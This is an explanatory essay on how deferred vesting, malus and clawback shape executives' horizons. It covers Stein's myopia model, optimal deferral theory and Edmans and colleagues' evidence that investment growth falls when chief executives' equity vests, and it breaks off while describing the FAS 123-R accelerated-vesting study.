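# Deferred Vesting, Malus and Clawback: Do They Lengthen Executives' Horizons, and What Do They Suggest for AI Agents?

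## What deferral, malus and clawback are, and the problem they address

Deferral, malus and clawback are features of executive pay. Deferral means paying an award, or letting it vest, some years after the work it rewards. Malus means cancelling or reducing an award before it vests or is paid. Clawback means recovering pay after the executive has received it. Companies use all three, and regulators require some of them, because the results of a decision often become clear long after the executive has received a bonus for it.

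A chief executive who can sell shares next month can gain by cutting a maintenance programme. The cut raises this quarter's profit, the share price goes up, and the chief executive sells. When the plants start to fail five years later, somebody else owns the shares. Even an honest chief executive might do this, because it is easy to find reasons why the maintenance was wasteful. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), cited in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016), 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet an earnings target.

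Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the shareholders) hires an agent (the executive) whose interests differ from the principal's. If shareholders could see every choice the executive made, they could forbid the bad ones. They see profits and the share price, but not which useful spending the executive skipped. Economists call this problem hidden action. The harm of interest here is managerial myopia, in which managers give up larger gains later for smaller ones now because the current share price matters too much to them.

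### Why a clever stock market does not cure it

Investors know all this, and the economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that the trick therefore mostly would not work. If investors cannot be fooled, they will mark down the shares of a company that harms its own future, so managers who care about the share price will look after the long run. On this view, managers are short-sighted when they own too little stock.

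Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, built a model in which managers behave myopically even though investors are fully rational. A firm's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a part that is noise. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. The manager can raise this year's earnings without investors noticing, by "borrowing" from next year's, for instance by selling an asset too early or turning down a good project.

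The first dollar the manager borrows costs the firm 1 + *r* dollars next year, where *r* is the return shareholders require, so the firm loses nothing on it. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager gives up the weakest projects first and then better ones. The firm is therefore worth most when the manager borrows nothing.

Now let the manager sell a fraction π of his shares at this year's price and keep the rest. One more borrowed dollar does three things:

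1. It adds a dollar to this year's earnings.
2. It leads investors to raise their forecast for every later year by *a* dollars, where *a* is the weight they put on current earnings. The share price rises by *a*/*r*, and the manager collects that gain on the fraction he sells.
3. It costs the firm *c*′(*b*) dollars next year, where *b* is the amount borrowed. The manager bears that cost only on the fraction he keeps.

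He goes on borrowing until gain and cost balance:

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − π)] × [1 + π*a*/*r*]

If the manager sells no shares, π is zero and the right-hand side is 1 + *r*, the efficient level. With an illustrative required return of 10% and a weight of 0.2 on current earnings, a manager who sells a tenth of his shares will give up as much as $1.47 next year to show one more dollar now. A manager who sells a fifth will give up as much as about $1.93. The manager who sells a tenth rejects hidden projects that would return 40%, even though shareholders would accept 11%.

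Investors are not fooled. They know the manager's incentives, so they work out how much he inflates the figures and subtract it. He keeps inflating them because investors would subtract the same amount from honest accounts, which would then look like a bad year. The firm loses good projects as a result. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would do better with no inflation and no discounting, but if investors took the figures at face value, the manager would gain by inflating them.

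The theory depends heavily on investment being hidden. Investors cannot easily distinguish extra staff for client service, or low prices meant to win market share, from ordinary costs and weak sales, whereas a new factory is easy to see. The pressure is also weaker where current earnings reveal little about the future, as at a biotechnology start-up with no product. Hidden investment makes the theory hard to test, as Stein admits, because accounts best record the kinds of spending that managers are least likely to sacrifice. Jensen's side is also right that pressure from the share price can end a manager's pet projects along with the good ones, and outsiders will struggle to tell which happened.

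The manager's own share sales, the threat of a takeover at the market price, and the need to issue new shares can each raise π above zero. Deferral addresses only the first. A chief executive who cannot sell shares for ten years may still worry about a hostile bid next spring.

### What sets the horizon

Edmans and colleagues write down the wealth of a chief executive in the form that models of myopia usually take. Counting quarters from the present one, it is:

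*W* = *S* + α × [ω₀*P*₀ + ω₁E(*P*₁) + ω₂E(*P*₂) + …]

Wealth, *W*, is cash salary, *S*, plus the proceeds from selling the executive's α shares. The executive sells the fraction ω₀ now at today's price, *P*₀, and the fractions ω₁, ω₂ and so on in later quarters at the prices then. The E marks expected values, since later prices are not yet known. The fractions add up to one.

An executive's incentive horizon is how far into the future results still affect their wealth. It depends on the fractions in the equation, not on the number of shares. Suppose some action raises today's price by $1 and lowers every later price by $2. An executive who has 100,000 shares and will sell 80,000 of them now gains $80,000 on those and loses $40,000 on the rest, for a net gain of $40,000. If the same executive will sell only 10,000 now, the gain is $10,000 and the loss is $180,000. The action is profitable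 for anyone who plans to sell more than two thirds of their shares now, however many they own.

Owning more stock gives executives more to gain or lose from the share price, but it lengthens their horizons only if they have to keep the stock or want to. So the common advice to make executives own more stock is incomplete.

Shares or options vest when they become the executive's own and leaving no longer forfeits them. Vesting matters for the horizon because executives tend to sell around then. Someone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to spread the risk, and vesting shares usually bring a tax bill. Many companies also require executives to own a minimum stake, which typically only vested shares can satisfy, so each new batch that vests frees the executive to sell some. Edmans and colleagues therefore use the value of equity about to vest to measure short-term concern,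 and find that investment growth falls when more of it vests.

In their American data for 2006 to 2010, the average chief executive had $785,000 of equity vesting in a quarter and about $5.7 million that would vest only after the current year. Vesting was uneven, and in 62% of quarters there was none. The larger, later holding limits the damage, because a rational executive will not wreck the company to raise the price of the equity about to vest.

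### One award of $1 million, from grant to sale

For example, an executive might receive 100,000 shares when the price is $10. Of these, 60,000 vest after three years if the executive is still employed. The other 40,000 vest on the same day, but only if profit over the three years also reaches a target. The executive then owns the vested shares but may not sell them during a two-year holding period. The company can claw the award back for three years after vesting.

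These terms are invented but ordinary. In the 2018 edition of the British corporate governance code, the Financial Reporting Council called for vesting and holding periods that total at least five years. Its *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) has since replaced that edition. Both work on a "comply or explain" basis, which means a company may depart from a provision if it gives its reasons. Outside banking, stated clawback periods run from two to five years after vesting, most often two or three, according to *Malus and clawback* (2024), a guide by the consultancy WTW.

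| Stage | What the executive has | What the company can still take, and on what ground | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to vesting, years 1 to 3 | A conditional promise of 100,000 shares | Everything: forfeiture if the executive leaves, malus for misconduct or another ground in the plan | The plan's rules on leaving; the remuneration committee on malus |
| Vesting, end of year 3 | Up to 100,000 shares | The 40,000, if profit missed the target | A formula, which the committee may override |
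| Holding period, years 4 and 5 | Shares the executive cannot sell | Everything, by clawback, on the grounds in the plan; leaving is no longer one of them | The committee |
| After sale, year 6 | Cash | The same, but the executive now has to hand over money | The committee, and a court if the executive refuses |
| From year 7 | Cash | Nothing under the plan | Nobody |

The remuneration committee is the group of non-executive directors that sets executives' pay.

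A holding period that runs to the end of year 5 exposes the executive to the share price for as long as five-year vesting would. The two differ when an executive leaves early. An executive who resigns in year 4 keeps shares that have vested but loses shares that have not.

A fall in the share price also reduces the award without a committee's decision. If the price has fallen to $6 when the executive finally sells, the award brings in $600,000, which is $400,000 less than its original value, and nobody has to prove anything. A trick that lifts the price just before vesting gains this executive nothing unless the effect lasts another two years. Malus and clawback are for problems that the share price doesn't reflect, or reflects too late.

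### Cases that are easy to confuse

If the executive resigns in year 2 to join a competitor, all 100,000 shares lapse. This is called forfeiture, and it implies no criticism of the executive's work. Under typical terms, such as those in British American Tobacco's *Executive Directors' service contracts*, share awards survive death, disability, ill-health or redundancy, and otherwise lapse at once unless the committee decides differently. An executive who is allowed to keep awards after leaving is called a "good leaver".

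If the executive instead stays but profit misses the target, the 40,000 shares never vest. The company has taken nothing back, because the executive never met the terms.

Malus requires a further decision. In year 2 the company learns that the executive concealed a safety problem, and the committee cancels the award. If the investigation opens only a month before vesting, the company has a strong reason to pause vesting, because afterwards it would have to recover the shares from the executive. In *Remuneration* (2025), the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British bank supervisor, says it expects banks to freeze vesting until the investigation ends and the firm has decided whether to cancel the award.

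Malus for poor results is harder to classify, because it resembles a missed performance target. Suppose the executive did nothing dishonest, but loans made in year 1 turn bad in year 3. The supervisor's grounds for malus include a material downturn in performance, and also a failure of risk management, even if it caused no loss. Banks should also consider cutting the pay of people who were not directly culpable, such as senior staff who ought to have known. A company sets the test and the consequence of a performance target in advance, whereas under malus the committee judges afterwards and can cancel awards that the executive earned in a different year from the one in which things went wrong.

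An honest accounting error has the opposite result. In year 4 the company discovers that it mistakenly overstated profit and had actually missed the target. The executive had no part in the error. Under Rule 10D-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a listed company must recover the excess pay regardless of misconduct or fault, as JD Supra's *What You Need to Know About the SEC's Final Clawback Rules* explains. Here, the company must recover the 40,000 shares that depended on profit. The executive keeps the other 60,000, which depended only on staying. This leaves the executive with the same number of shares as if the company had reported the correct profit at the start, though the recovery can feel harsh.

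Even malus and clawback can overlap. Governance Intelligence's *What you need to know about the SEC's clawback rules* notes that, under the same rule, pay can count as "received" while the executive must still stay employed to keep it. If that pay is in shares, cancelling them is recovery in American law but malus by the definitions used here, because the shares have not vested.

### Three questions for any scheme

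Three features of a scheme matter more than its label: how long the pay stays at risk, what evidence the company needs to revoke it, and who decides.

The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes* lists what British listed companies should disclose about malus and clawback in their annual reports: the circumstances in which they could use either power, the period in which they could use it and why they chose that period, and whether they used either power in the last year.

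The grounds for malus and clawback range from nearly mechanical to very loose in the evidence they require. The Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) suggests erroneous data, misstated accounts, misconduct, serious reputational damage and corporate failure. Two accountants could probably agree on whether the accounts were wrong, but it is less clear how much reputational damage counts as "serious". A loose ground covers harms that nobody foresaw when the company wrote the plan, but it is a weaker guide to conduct because the executive is less sure which behaviour will cost money.

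The outcome therefore depends heavily on who decides. The Prudential Regulation Authority wants a bank's risk, audit and legal staff to supply information and the person under investigation to have a say, while the remuneration committee keeps full discretion to add new grounds. Such a committee can act on a harm that no formula anticipated, but it can also take no action against a chief executive it likes, even when the case is strong.

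## How long pay should be delayed in theory

A company that pays a bonus the day after a decision can reward only what it knows by then. If it waits, it learns more about whether the decision was sound. But most executives would rather have the money sooner, so the company has to promise more to make up for the delay. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out the payment date at which these two effects balance.

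In the model, the executive makes a single choice at the start between careful management, which takes more effort, and careless management. The company never sees this choice, only a record of profits, defaults, reviews or anything else a contract can mention, which gets longer over time. The company can commit to any rule that bases pay on this record, as long as pay is never negative.

### What the company learns by waiting

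The likelihood ratio measures how good a record is as evidence. It is the probability of the record under careless management divided by its probability under careful management. If 78% of careful managers but only 29% of careless ones get through five years without a disaster, the ratio for a clean five-year record is about 0.37. Hoffmann and colleagues subtract the ratio from one, which gives a score of 0.63. The score is zero when the record is equally likely under either kind of management, so the company learns nothing from it, and one when no careless manager could have produced it.

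If the executive doesn't mind risk, the company should pay only for the record with the highest possible score, because a dollar paid for that record gives the executive the strongest incentive to take care. That record can include a failure. In an example from Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's 2019 working paper, a short-term strategy succeeds half the time in each period. The long-term strategy that the company wants succeeds only a third of the time in the first period, but five ninths of the time in the second. A failure followed by a success is the best evidence that the executive chose the long-term strategy, so the bonus should reward that record.

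Extending an executive's record cannot make it worse evidence, because a company with ten years of data can always ignore the last five. This holds even though a single late figure, such as the share price in year ten, may be very noisy. An individual executive's score can fall, for instance after a disaster. But a careful executive's score is a martingale, which means its expected value tomorrow equals its value today, so if some news can lower it, other news must be able to raise it. The highest score anyone could have by year ten is therefore at least as high as the highest possible by year five.

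### A bonus that lapses if there is a disaster

In a simple case, careless management makes disasters more frequent by *k* a year. The executive discounts future money by *d* a year more than the company does. The company pays a bonus at date *T* if no disaster has happened by then. The cheapest date follows in four steps:

1. A careless executive is less likely than a careful one to reach *T* without a disaster. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(−*kT*). Disasters that would happen anyway affect both equally and drop out.
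2. Let *V* be what the bonus is worth to a careful executive at the start, allowing for the delay and the chance of a disaster. To a careless executive it is worth *V* × exp(−*kT*), so care adds *V* × [1 − exp(−*kT*)].
3. If care costs the executive *C*, the bonus works only when that gain is at least *C*. The smallest bonus that works has *V* = *C* / [1 − exp(−*kT*)].
4. The company is more patient, so a bonus worth *V* to the executive costs the company *V* × exp(*dT*).

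The company's total cost is *C* × exp(*dT*) / [1 − exp(−*kT*)]. This is lowest where exp(−*dT*) × [1 − exp(−*kT*)] is highest. Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives:

*k* exp(−*kT*) = *d* [1 − exp(−*kT*)]

Rearranging gives exp(*kT*) = 1 + *k*/*d*, and so:

*T* = (1/*k*) ln(1 + *k*/*d*)

The company should keep waiting as long as its evidence improves by a larger percentage each year than the cost of delay, *d*. If *k* is 0.2, so that carelessness adds one disaster every five years on average, the best delay is about 8 years when *d* is 0.05, 5.5 years when it is 0.10, and 3.5 years when it is 0.20.

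The table shows what happens if the company picks a different date, with *k* = 0.2, *d* = 0.10 and a cost of care of $100,000.

| Payment date | Value of the bonus to the executive | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $552,000 | $610,000 |
| 3 years | $222,000 | $299,000 |
| 5.5 years | $150,000 | $260,000 |
| 10 years | $116,000 | $314,000 |

Compared with paying after 5.5 years, paying after one year more than doubles the company's cost, because the evidence by then is so weak that only a very large bonus makes care worthwhile for the executive. Paying after three years adds about 15%, and paying after ten adds about 21%, so a company loses little if it gets the date roughly right. Executives are much better off with early payment, so they have good reason to resist deferral even when it saves the company money.

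This illustration assumes that the executive is risk-neutral and has no outside offer good enough to affect the contract. It also assumes that evidence arrives steadily. If careful and careless lending produced the same number of defaults for the first three years, the company would learn nothing in that time, and the best date would move from 5.5 years to 8.5.

Nobody knows *k* precisely, but there is some evidence on *d*. Fortune's *Time to rethink long-term incentives for executives* (2012) describes a survey in which executives discounted future payments by roughly 30% a year, while most companies' accounts used 5%. Pepper (2017), in *Applying economic psychology to the problem of executive compensation*, also finds that executives discount the future very heavily. A gap of 25 percentage points would put the best date in the example at about three years. Some of that 30% may reflect executives'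 doubt about whether they will ever get the money, but the company has to compensate them for that doubt as well as for their impatience. Anyone who wants executives to wait seven or ten years therefore needs to show that the important evidence arrives that late.

### Outside offers and dislike of risk

In the example, waiting lets the company offer a smaller package. An executive with a good offer elsewhere will not accept one, so the company loses this reason to wait.

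Suppose the executive in the table will take the job only for a package worth $300,000, twice the value of the best bonus. The executive then has more to lose from a disaster, so weaker evidence is enough to make care worthwhile. The company needs a score of only one third, which a clean record reaches after about two years instead of 5.5. Higher pay therefore shortens the delay in this case, which counts against the view that the most highly paid people should always wait longest.

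With an outside offer, the best contract may also need two payment dates, though never more than two if the executive is neutral towards risk. The second date is needed when evidence arrives in bursts. A drug company, for example, might learn a little from early tests and much more from a trial six years later. It can pay the executive once early, mainly to match the outside offer, and again after the trial to reward the right choice. In the disaster example, evidence arrives smoothly, so one date is enough.

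The model also implies that pay should be delayed longer where good management is harder to induce, and at companies that learn little at first and much more later, as many research-heavy companies do. Hoffmann and colleagues cite consistent evidence from Gopalan and others (2014), who found that pay duration (the average time until the parts of a package vest, weighted by their value) is longer at companies that spend more on research and have more room to grow. Other factors could produce the same pattern.

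Real executives dislike risk. In PwC's *The Psychology of Incentives 2024* (2024), only 30% of the executives surveyed chose a riskier bonus over fixed pay of lower value. A company would have to pay such people a large premium to accept an all-or-nothing payment on a single date. It does better to spread payments over several dates and to pay something for good records as well as for the best one.

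The hurdle for a given payment should then rise over time. Because the executive is impatient, the company must pay more in year eight than in year four to give the executive the same value, so it should make the later payment only for a record that is stronger evidence of care. Similarly, private equity contracts often require fund managers to clear a growing hurdle before they share in the profits. If there is also a limit on how fast the company can pay, an executive who has gone long enough without a disaster may continue to receive money for a while after one happens. These payments are partly a reward for the years before the disaster, even though they look like a reward for failure.

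### The last years before retirement

In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, the executive acts only once, whereas a real chief executive makes new decisions every year until leaving. Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, study a risk-averse chief executive who keeps choosing how hard to work and how much to manipulate results. Effort and manipulation both raise measured performance now, but manipulation also damages the company, and that damage takes time to appear.

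Suppose the chief executive will serve ten years and the company ties pay equally strongly to each year's results. The pay for year eight encourages both hard work and manipulation in that year. It also discourages manipulation in earlier years, because some of the damage would appear in year eight and reduce that pay. Manipulation grows as retirement approaches because the chief executive has fewer years of future pay to protect. Eight remain in year two and none in year ten, when the successor inherits the damage. Marinovic and Varas cite Dechow and Sloan (1991), who argued that chief executives tend to cut research spending at the end of their time in office.

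If some pay vests after departure, the executive still has money at stake when the damage appears. The best contract in Marinovic and Varas's model defers some pay this way, but not enough to stop all manipulation. After retirement, exposure to the share price can no longer encourage effort, but it still imposes risk, which the company has to pay the executive to bear. Deferring pay while the executive is still in the job is more useful to the company because that exposure also encourages effort. Stopping all manipulation would also require weaker rewards for current performance, and the executive would then work less, so the company accepts some manipulation.

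Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues (2012) take the stricter view in *Dynamic CEO Compensation* that a large company should prevent all short-termism. They argue that the harm from short-termism grows with the size of the company, while the cost of preventing it grows only with the chief executive's pay, which is far smaller. They prove a result of this kind for effort but only conjecture it for short-termism. Their argument is persuasive for giant companies, where a loss of 1% of value can exceed everything the chief executive earns. Marinovic and Varas can more easily explain why manipulation is so common under existing contracts, although badly designed contracts would explain that too.

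Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues propose a "Dynamic Incentive Account". The company puts the present value of the chief executive's expected future pay into a locked account, partly in shares and partly in cash. Two rules govern the account.

The first rule keeps the proportion of shares high enough to motivate work. In the paper's example, a chief executive with a $10 million package is deciding whether to give up a week's holiday to work on a project that would raise the company's value by 10%. The holiday is worth 6% of the package to the chief executive, or $600,000. If the package holds $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, the project would raise the value of the shares by $600,000, just enough to make up for the lost holiday. If the share price then halves, the package is worth $7 million and the holiday $420,000, but the project would add only $300,000 to the remaining $3 million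 of shares. The account therefore uses $1.2 million of its cash to buy more shares. This gives the chief executive nothing extra, unlike granting new options after a price fall.

The second rule releases only a set percentage of the account each year. If short-termism were impossible, the account could be paid out in full at retirement. Otherwise, the executive must stay exposed to the company's results for as long as the damage from manipulation can remain hidden. If an executive can hide the damage for four years, the last payment should come four years after departure. The exposure after departure can be small if manipulation is inefficient, meaning that it causes a large future loss for only a small gain today.

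After a price rise, some of the account's shares can be sold to reduce the chief executive's risk, but the chief executive can't withdraw the cash yet, in case the price was inflated. In Marinovic and Varas's contract, by contrast, good results bring vesting forward. Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues warn that this may tempt an executive to inflate the price and cash out. They also prefer gradual vesting to clawback, because the board doesn't have to decide anything once the account is running.

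Vesting after departure has some precedent. When Stanley O'Neal left the bank Merrill Lynch, his severance agreement let his unvested shares continue to vest on their original schedule. *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux 2011) shows that if chief executives instead forfeit unvested options when they leave, long vesting can even encourage short-termism when the company may replace them before the options vest.

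### Can the company keep its promise to pay late?

These contracts work only if the company sticks to them, and it has a reason to renegotiate. Suppose an executive is due $1 million in four years for work already done, so the delay can no longer motivate that work. With *d* at 0.10, the promise is worth about $670,000 to the executive today. If we ignore the company's own discounting, it could offer $800,000 now and both sides would gain. But an executive who expects such an offer won't believe in the four-year delay in the first place, and will manage the company as if the pay will come sooner.

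Axelson and Baliga (2008), in *Liquidity and Manipulation of Executive Compensation Schemes*, show that if both sides can see the early results, nothing prevents this renegotiation, and long-term contracts become short-term ones. Long-term contracts can survive if executives can hide bad news, because the executives most eager to cash out early will then be those who know that trouble is coming. A company that understands this will offer them little, so most of the deferred pay stays deferred. Manipulation therefore makes early results less useful, but it also makes the promise to pay late more credible. Axelson and Baliga conclude that laws forcing companies to be more transparent could destroy useful long-term incentives.

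That conclusion depends on both sides being free to change the deal. A rule that forbids early payment would make the promise credible without anyone hiding anything. However, *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) finds that compulsory deferral makes bankers less careful under some conditions. A company that expects to hire more executives also has a reputation to protect, because future hires will notice if it always pays early.

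Companies do abandon deferral in practice. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* covers 723 firms that removed the vesting periods on their chief executives' options, which let them avoid an accounting charge. Executives can sometimes end the deferral themselves. According to press reports that Axelson and Baliga cite, top executives at the energy company Enron withdrew $32 million from their deferred pay accounts in the year before it went bankrupt. They accepted a 10% penalty, which is small for someone who expects bankruptcy.

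### Is the later news about the executive?

The claim that evidence can only improve with time assumes that the company weighs its whole record correctly. A longer wait for the same shares does not necessarily make pay a better measure of what the executive did. The share price in year eight also reflects interest rates, competitors and the successor's decisions, and an executive who still holds shares bears all of that risk. If a share's yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 30%, the standard deviation over five years is about 67%. A risk-averse executive will want compensation for the added risk, even if the extra years reveal nothing about past decisions.

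Tying pay to the stock price is most troublesome after an executive leaves. In the model of Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, investors already expect the successor to work normally, so the price moves when the successor surprises them or when something unrelated happens, and the retired executive controls neither. The only reason to keep tying the executive's pay to the price is that damage from earlier manipulation can still appear in it. Once no more such damage can appear, the company should stop.

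A company can remove some of the luck from executives' pay by comparing its shares with those of its industry. Axelson and Baliga see a drawback in this too, because it can make the pay easier to renegotiate. If the executive learns about the industry's prospects before investors do, tying pay to those prospects makes it harder to renegotiate, just as hidden bad news does. This may be one reason companies so often reward executives when the market rises, though generous boards would do the same.

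The bonus in the disaster example avoids much of this noise because it depends on one kind of event, which careless management makes more likely. Malus for bad loans or a concealed safety problem works in a similar way, but only if the company can say in advance which events count, and if those events happen less often under careful managers than under careless ones.

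## Whether executives cut investment when their shares are about to vest

In Stein's model, executives who are about to sell shares invest too little. Comparing investment at companies where pay vests quickly with investment at companies where it vests slowly would not reliably test this prediction, because boards choose the vesting schedules. They tend to choose longer ones where there is more to invest in, as the figures of Gopalan and others on pay duration suggest. A company with few good projects might give its chief executive a short schedule and also invest little, without one causing the other.

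Executives' own share sales are no better as a measure. A chief executive who privately learns that a product is failing has good reason both to sell shares and to stop spending on the product, so sales and cuts would go together even if nobody had behaved badly. Executives also sell shares to pay for unexpected expenses such as a divorce, and those sales can't have influenced a budget set months earlier.

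Total shareholdings don't measure an executive's horizon either, which may be why earlier studies disagree. Edmans and colleagues cite three studies that link larger holdings to manipulated earnings and one that finds no link to accounting fraud.

A good test needs something that pushes the executive to sell shares now but was decided long before. A vesting date nearly meets this requirement. The board usually set it several years earlier, when it made the grant, and the executive has known it since then.

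### Measuring what vests each quarter

Since 2006, American companies have had to disclose each share and option award that their top executives hold. Edmans and colleagues take these disclosures for fiscal years 2007 to 2010 from the data company Equilar. Their sample excludes financial firms and utilities and contains 26,724 quarters of data on chief executives at 2,043 companies.

The disclosures show what vested in each year, so the researchers have to infer the quarter. Options usually vest and expire on anniversaries of the grant, so the expiry date reveals the quarter in which they vest. Shares don't expire, so the researchers assume that the company made older share grants at the same times of year as later ones. They count each option as a fraction of a share, based on how much its value changes when the share price changes by a dollar.

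James McCann, chief executive of the online florist 1-800-Flowers.com, is one example. About $301,000 of his equity vested in the last three months of 2008. It consisted of 20,000 options, equivalent to about 16,300 shares, and an estimated 33,700 shares, all valued at a share price of $6.02. None vested in the quarters on either side, and about $70,000 vested in the spring.

The researchers then estimate this equation:

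Δ*I* = *a* + *b* × *V* + controls

Δ*I* is the change in investment since the previous quarter, as a share of the company's assets, and *V* is the value of the equity that vests in the quarter. If executives are myopic, *b* should be negative. The controls cover the chief executive's other pay and shareholdings, age and time in the job, and the company's size, age, profits, cash, debt, recent share returns and market value relative to assets. The equation has a separate constant for each company, so it compares a company's heavy vesting quarters with its own light ones rather than with other companies' quarters. Similar adjustments remove the effects of bad years and of the seasons.

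The estimate of *b* is negative for all five measures of investment, which range from research spending alone to research plus net capital expenditure. It is statistically significant at the 1% level for four measures and at the 5% level for the other. When vesting equity is one standard deviation (about $2.3 million) higher, share sales in the same quarter are $140,000 higher, which is 16% of average sales. Growth in research plus net capital expenditure is also lower, by an annualised 0.2% of assets. That decline is 11% of the average investment-to-assets ratio, or $1.8 million a year at a company with the median assets of $856 million.

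Cuts in investment might cause vesting, rather than the other way round. If an award vests only when profit reaches a target, a chief executive could cut investment to reach it. But the result still holds when Edmans and colleagues keep only awards that vest with time. It is also clearer for options, which rarely have performance conditions, than for shares. When the two are tested separately, vesting options have a significant effect on four of the five measures and vesting shares on only two.

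The result is much weaker for the level of investment than for its growth. All five estimates for the level are negative, but only one is significant at the 5% level. Edmans and colleagues suggest this is because it is easier to slow the hiring of researchers than to lay off existing ones. That is plausible, and it means executives whose shares are about to vest typically postpone increases in investment rather than cut existing research.

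The sums of money are also puzzling. An extra dollar of vesting equity is associated with only about six cents of extra share sales in the same quarter. The median chief executive in the sample already had $13.3 million of vested equity, and McCann had about $235 million, so it is unclear why another batch would change their behavior. Part of the explanation is that many companies require executives to keep a minimum shareholding. Some executives also want to keep a certain share of the votes or show confidence in the company. But for a founder like McCann, the amount vesting in a quarter is probably a poor measure of how much the current share price matters. The effect must come mainly from executives who can sell more shares once their equity vests.

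Edmans and colleagues find that higher share sales are associated with lower investment growth when they use only the part of sales that vesting predicts. The relationship is close to zero when they use actual sales. They attribute this to unplanned sales, which don't affect investment and so hide the effect of planned sales.

### Getting the good news out before the sale

A company reports a quarter's earnings after the quarter ends. If the chief executive cuts spending in May and sells shares in June, the higher profit can raise the sale price only if investors learn of it before the sale.

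Investors do seem to hear good news sooner when more of the chief executive's equity is vesting. In those quarters, analysts raise their earnings forecasts by more, and companies issue more positive earnings guidance (public hints that earnings will be good) but no more negative guidance. In the three days around positive guidance, the share price rises 2.5% more than the market on average. In quarters with such guidance, 56% of the chief executive's share sales fall within the 15 trading days after it, compared with 33% if the sales were spread evenly.

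Part of that clustering is mechanical, because most companies forbid executives to trade for much of the quarter and open a trading window after announcing earnings, when they also issue most of their guidance. Executives profit from the higher price whether or not they planned the timing.

The actual earnings then tend to beat the analysts' forecast by a cent a share or less. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity makes such a narrow beat 4 percentage points more likely, compared with a usual rate of 11.1%, but has no significant effect on the chance of a larger one. A chief executive would aim for this result if they wanted the best share price when their equity vested without disappointing investors when earnings were announced.

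The average gain from selling after positive guidance is about $24,000, which seems a small reason for a chief executive to harm a company. Edmans and colleagues reply that people have broken the law for similar amounts. In one study of illegal insider trading in the 1980s, the median gain per security was about $35,000 in 2008 dollars. The $24,000 also excludes any price rise from interviews, press releases or other channels. Still, such a small gain fits a habit of postponing marginal projects better than deliberate harm to the company.

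A chief executive can also raise the share price without changing investment, by choosing when to release news. In *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (2018), Edmans and a different group of co-authors found that chief executives move news into the months when their equity vests and away from the months just before and after. Moving a press release by a few weeks does the company little harm, though whoever buys the chief executive's shares may lose money. The finding is relevant to investment mainly as evidence of motive, because it shows that executives pay special attention to the share price when their equity vests.

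### Myopia, thrift or a board with good foresight

The fall in investment growth has three possible explanations. Chief executives may be myopically giving up good projects to raise the share price. They may usually spend too much, and concern for the share price makes them cut waste, as Jensen would expect. Or boards may have scheduled equity to vest when they expected the company to run short of good projects.

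The last reading requires boards to predict years in advance the quarter in which opportunities will shrink, which would be hard. To test it, Edmans and colleagues drop every grant less than two years old, because older grants should be harder to time. The link with investment remains on all five measures, though on one it is significant only at the 10% level. The link is also stronger at large, old companies, although small, young companies with many opportunities would have the most reason to time vesting carefully. And if boards could predict the decline years ahead, analysts should know about it by the start of the quarter and have no reason to raise their forecasts during it.

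It is harder to rule out that the investment cuts are efficient. A chief executive who was cutting waste would probably also reduce other costs, but vesting has no significant link to sales growth, or to the cost of goods sold or operating expenses as a share of sales. This is weak evidence against efficient cuts, because a chief executive could close a useless research programme without spending any less on raw materials.

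The comparisons between companies are more informative. The table shows the annualised fall in investment growth associated with an extra $2.3 million of vesting equity, calculated from the estimates of Edmans and colleagues.

| How the sample is split | Fall in the first group, % of assets | Fall in the second group, % of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high ownership by institutions | 0.41 | 0.06 |
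| Few or many shareholders with at least 1% | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Older or younger chief executives | 0.37 | 0.01 |

None of the falls in the last column is distinguishable from zero, which fits the myopic reading. Large shareholders have reason to look beyond this quarter's earnings, so a cut in investment impresses them less. Younger chief executives have longer careers ahead in which a bad cut could damage their reputations. The age difference is less secure than the others because it isn't significant when the researchers measure capital expenditure before depreciation.

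Someone who thinks the cuts are efficient could answer that large shareholders had already stopped the waste, leaving the chief executive nothing to cut when equity vests. Edmans and colleagues accept that the ownership results don't settle this. It is harder to explain why younger chief executives would avoid cuts that improve the company.

Investment growth also partly recovers over the next three quarters, although not consistently on every measure. A chief executive would have reason to restart a good project once the shares had vested, but not a wasteful one. The recovery therefore supports the view that the cuts were short-sighted, but it also suggests they did less damage. A two-quarter delay may do almost no harm to a cement company but a great deal to a company racing a competitor to a patent.

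Together, the tests make it unlikely that boards' foresight explains the cuts, and they make myopia a more likely explanation than thrift. They can't prove myopia, because nobody can observe what the forgone projects would have earned.

### When hundreds of companies dropped vesting

*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, which Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner published in 2020, uses a change in accounting rules to test what happens when executives suddenly become free to cash in their stock options. This test depends less on ordinary vesting schedules. The American accounting standard FAS 123-R, issued in December 2004, required companies to count the value of stock options as an expense, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. A company could avoid the charge on these older options by letting them vest before the rule applied to it, and 723 companies did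 so.

Companies chose whether to accelerate vesting, so simply comparing those that did with those that did not would be misleading. But the deadline for complying with the rule depended on a company's fiscal year, which most companies had set long before the rule was proposed. The rule applied from the first fiscal year that began after 15 June 2005, so a company whose year ended in June had to comply from July 2005, while one whose year ended in May had until June 2006.

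Ladika and Sautner therefore use the fiscal year-end as an instrument. They look only at the differences in accelerated vesting that come from the deadline, and test whether investment fell where the deadline came early. According to the 2014 draft of *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, companies with year-ends from June to December were 78% more likely than the others to accelerate vesting in 2005. They also ran the same test on the years before the rule and found no relationship with investment.

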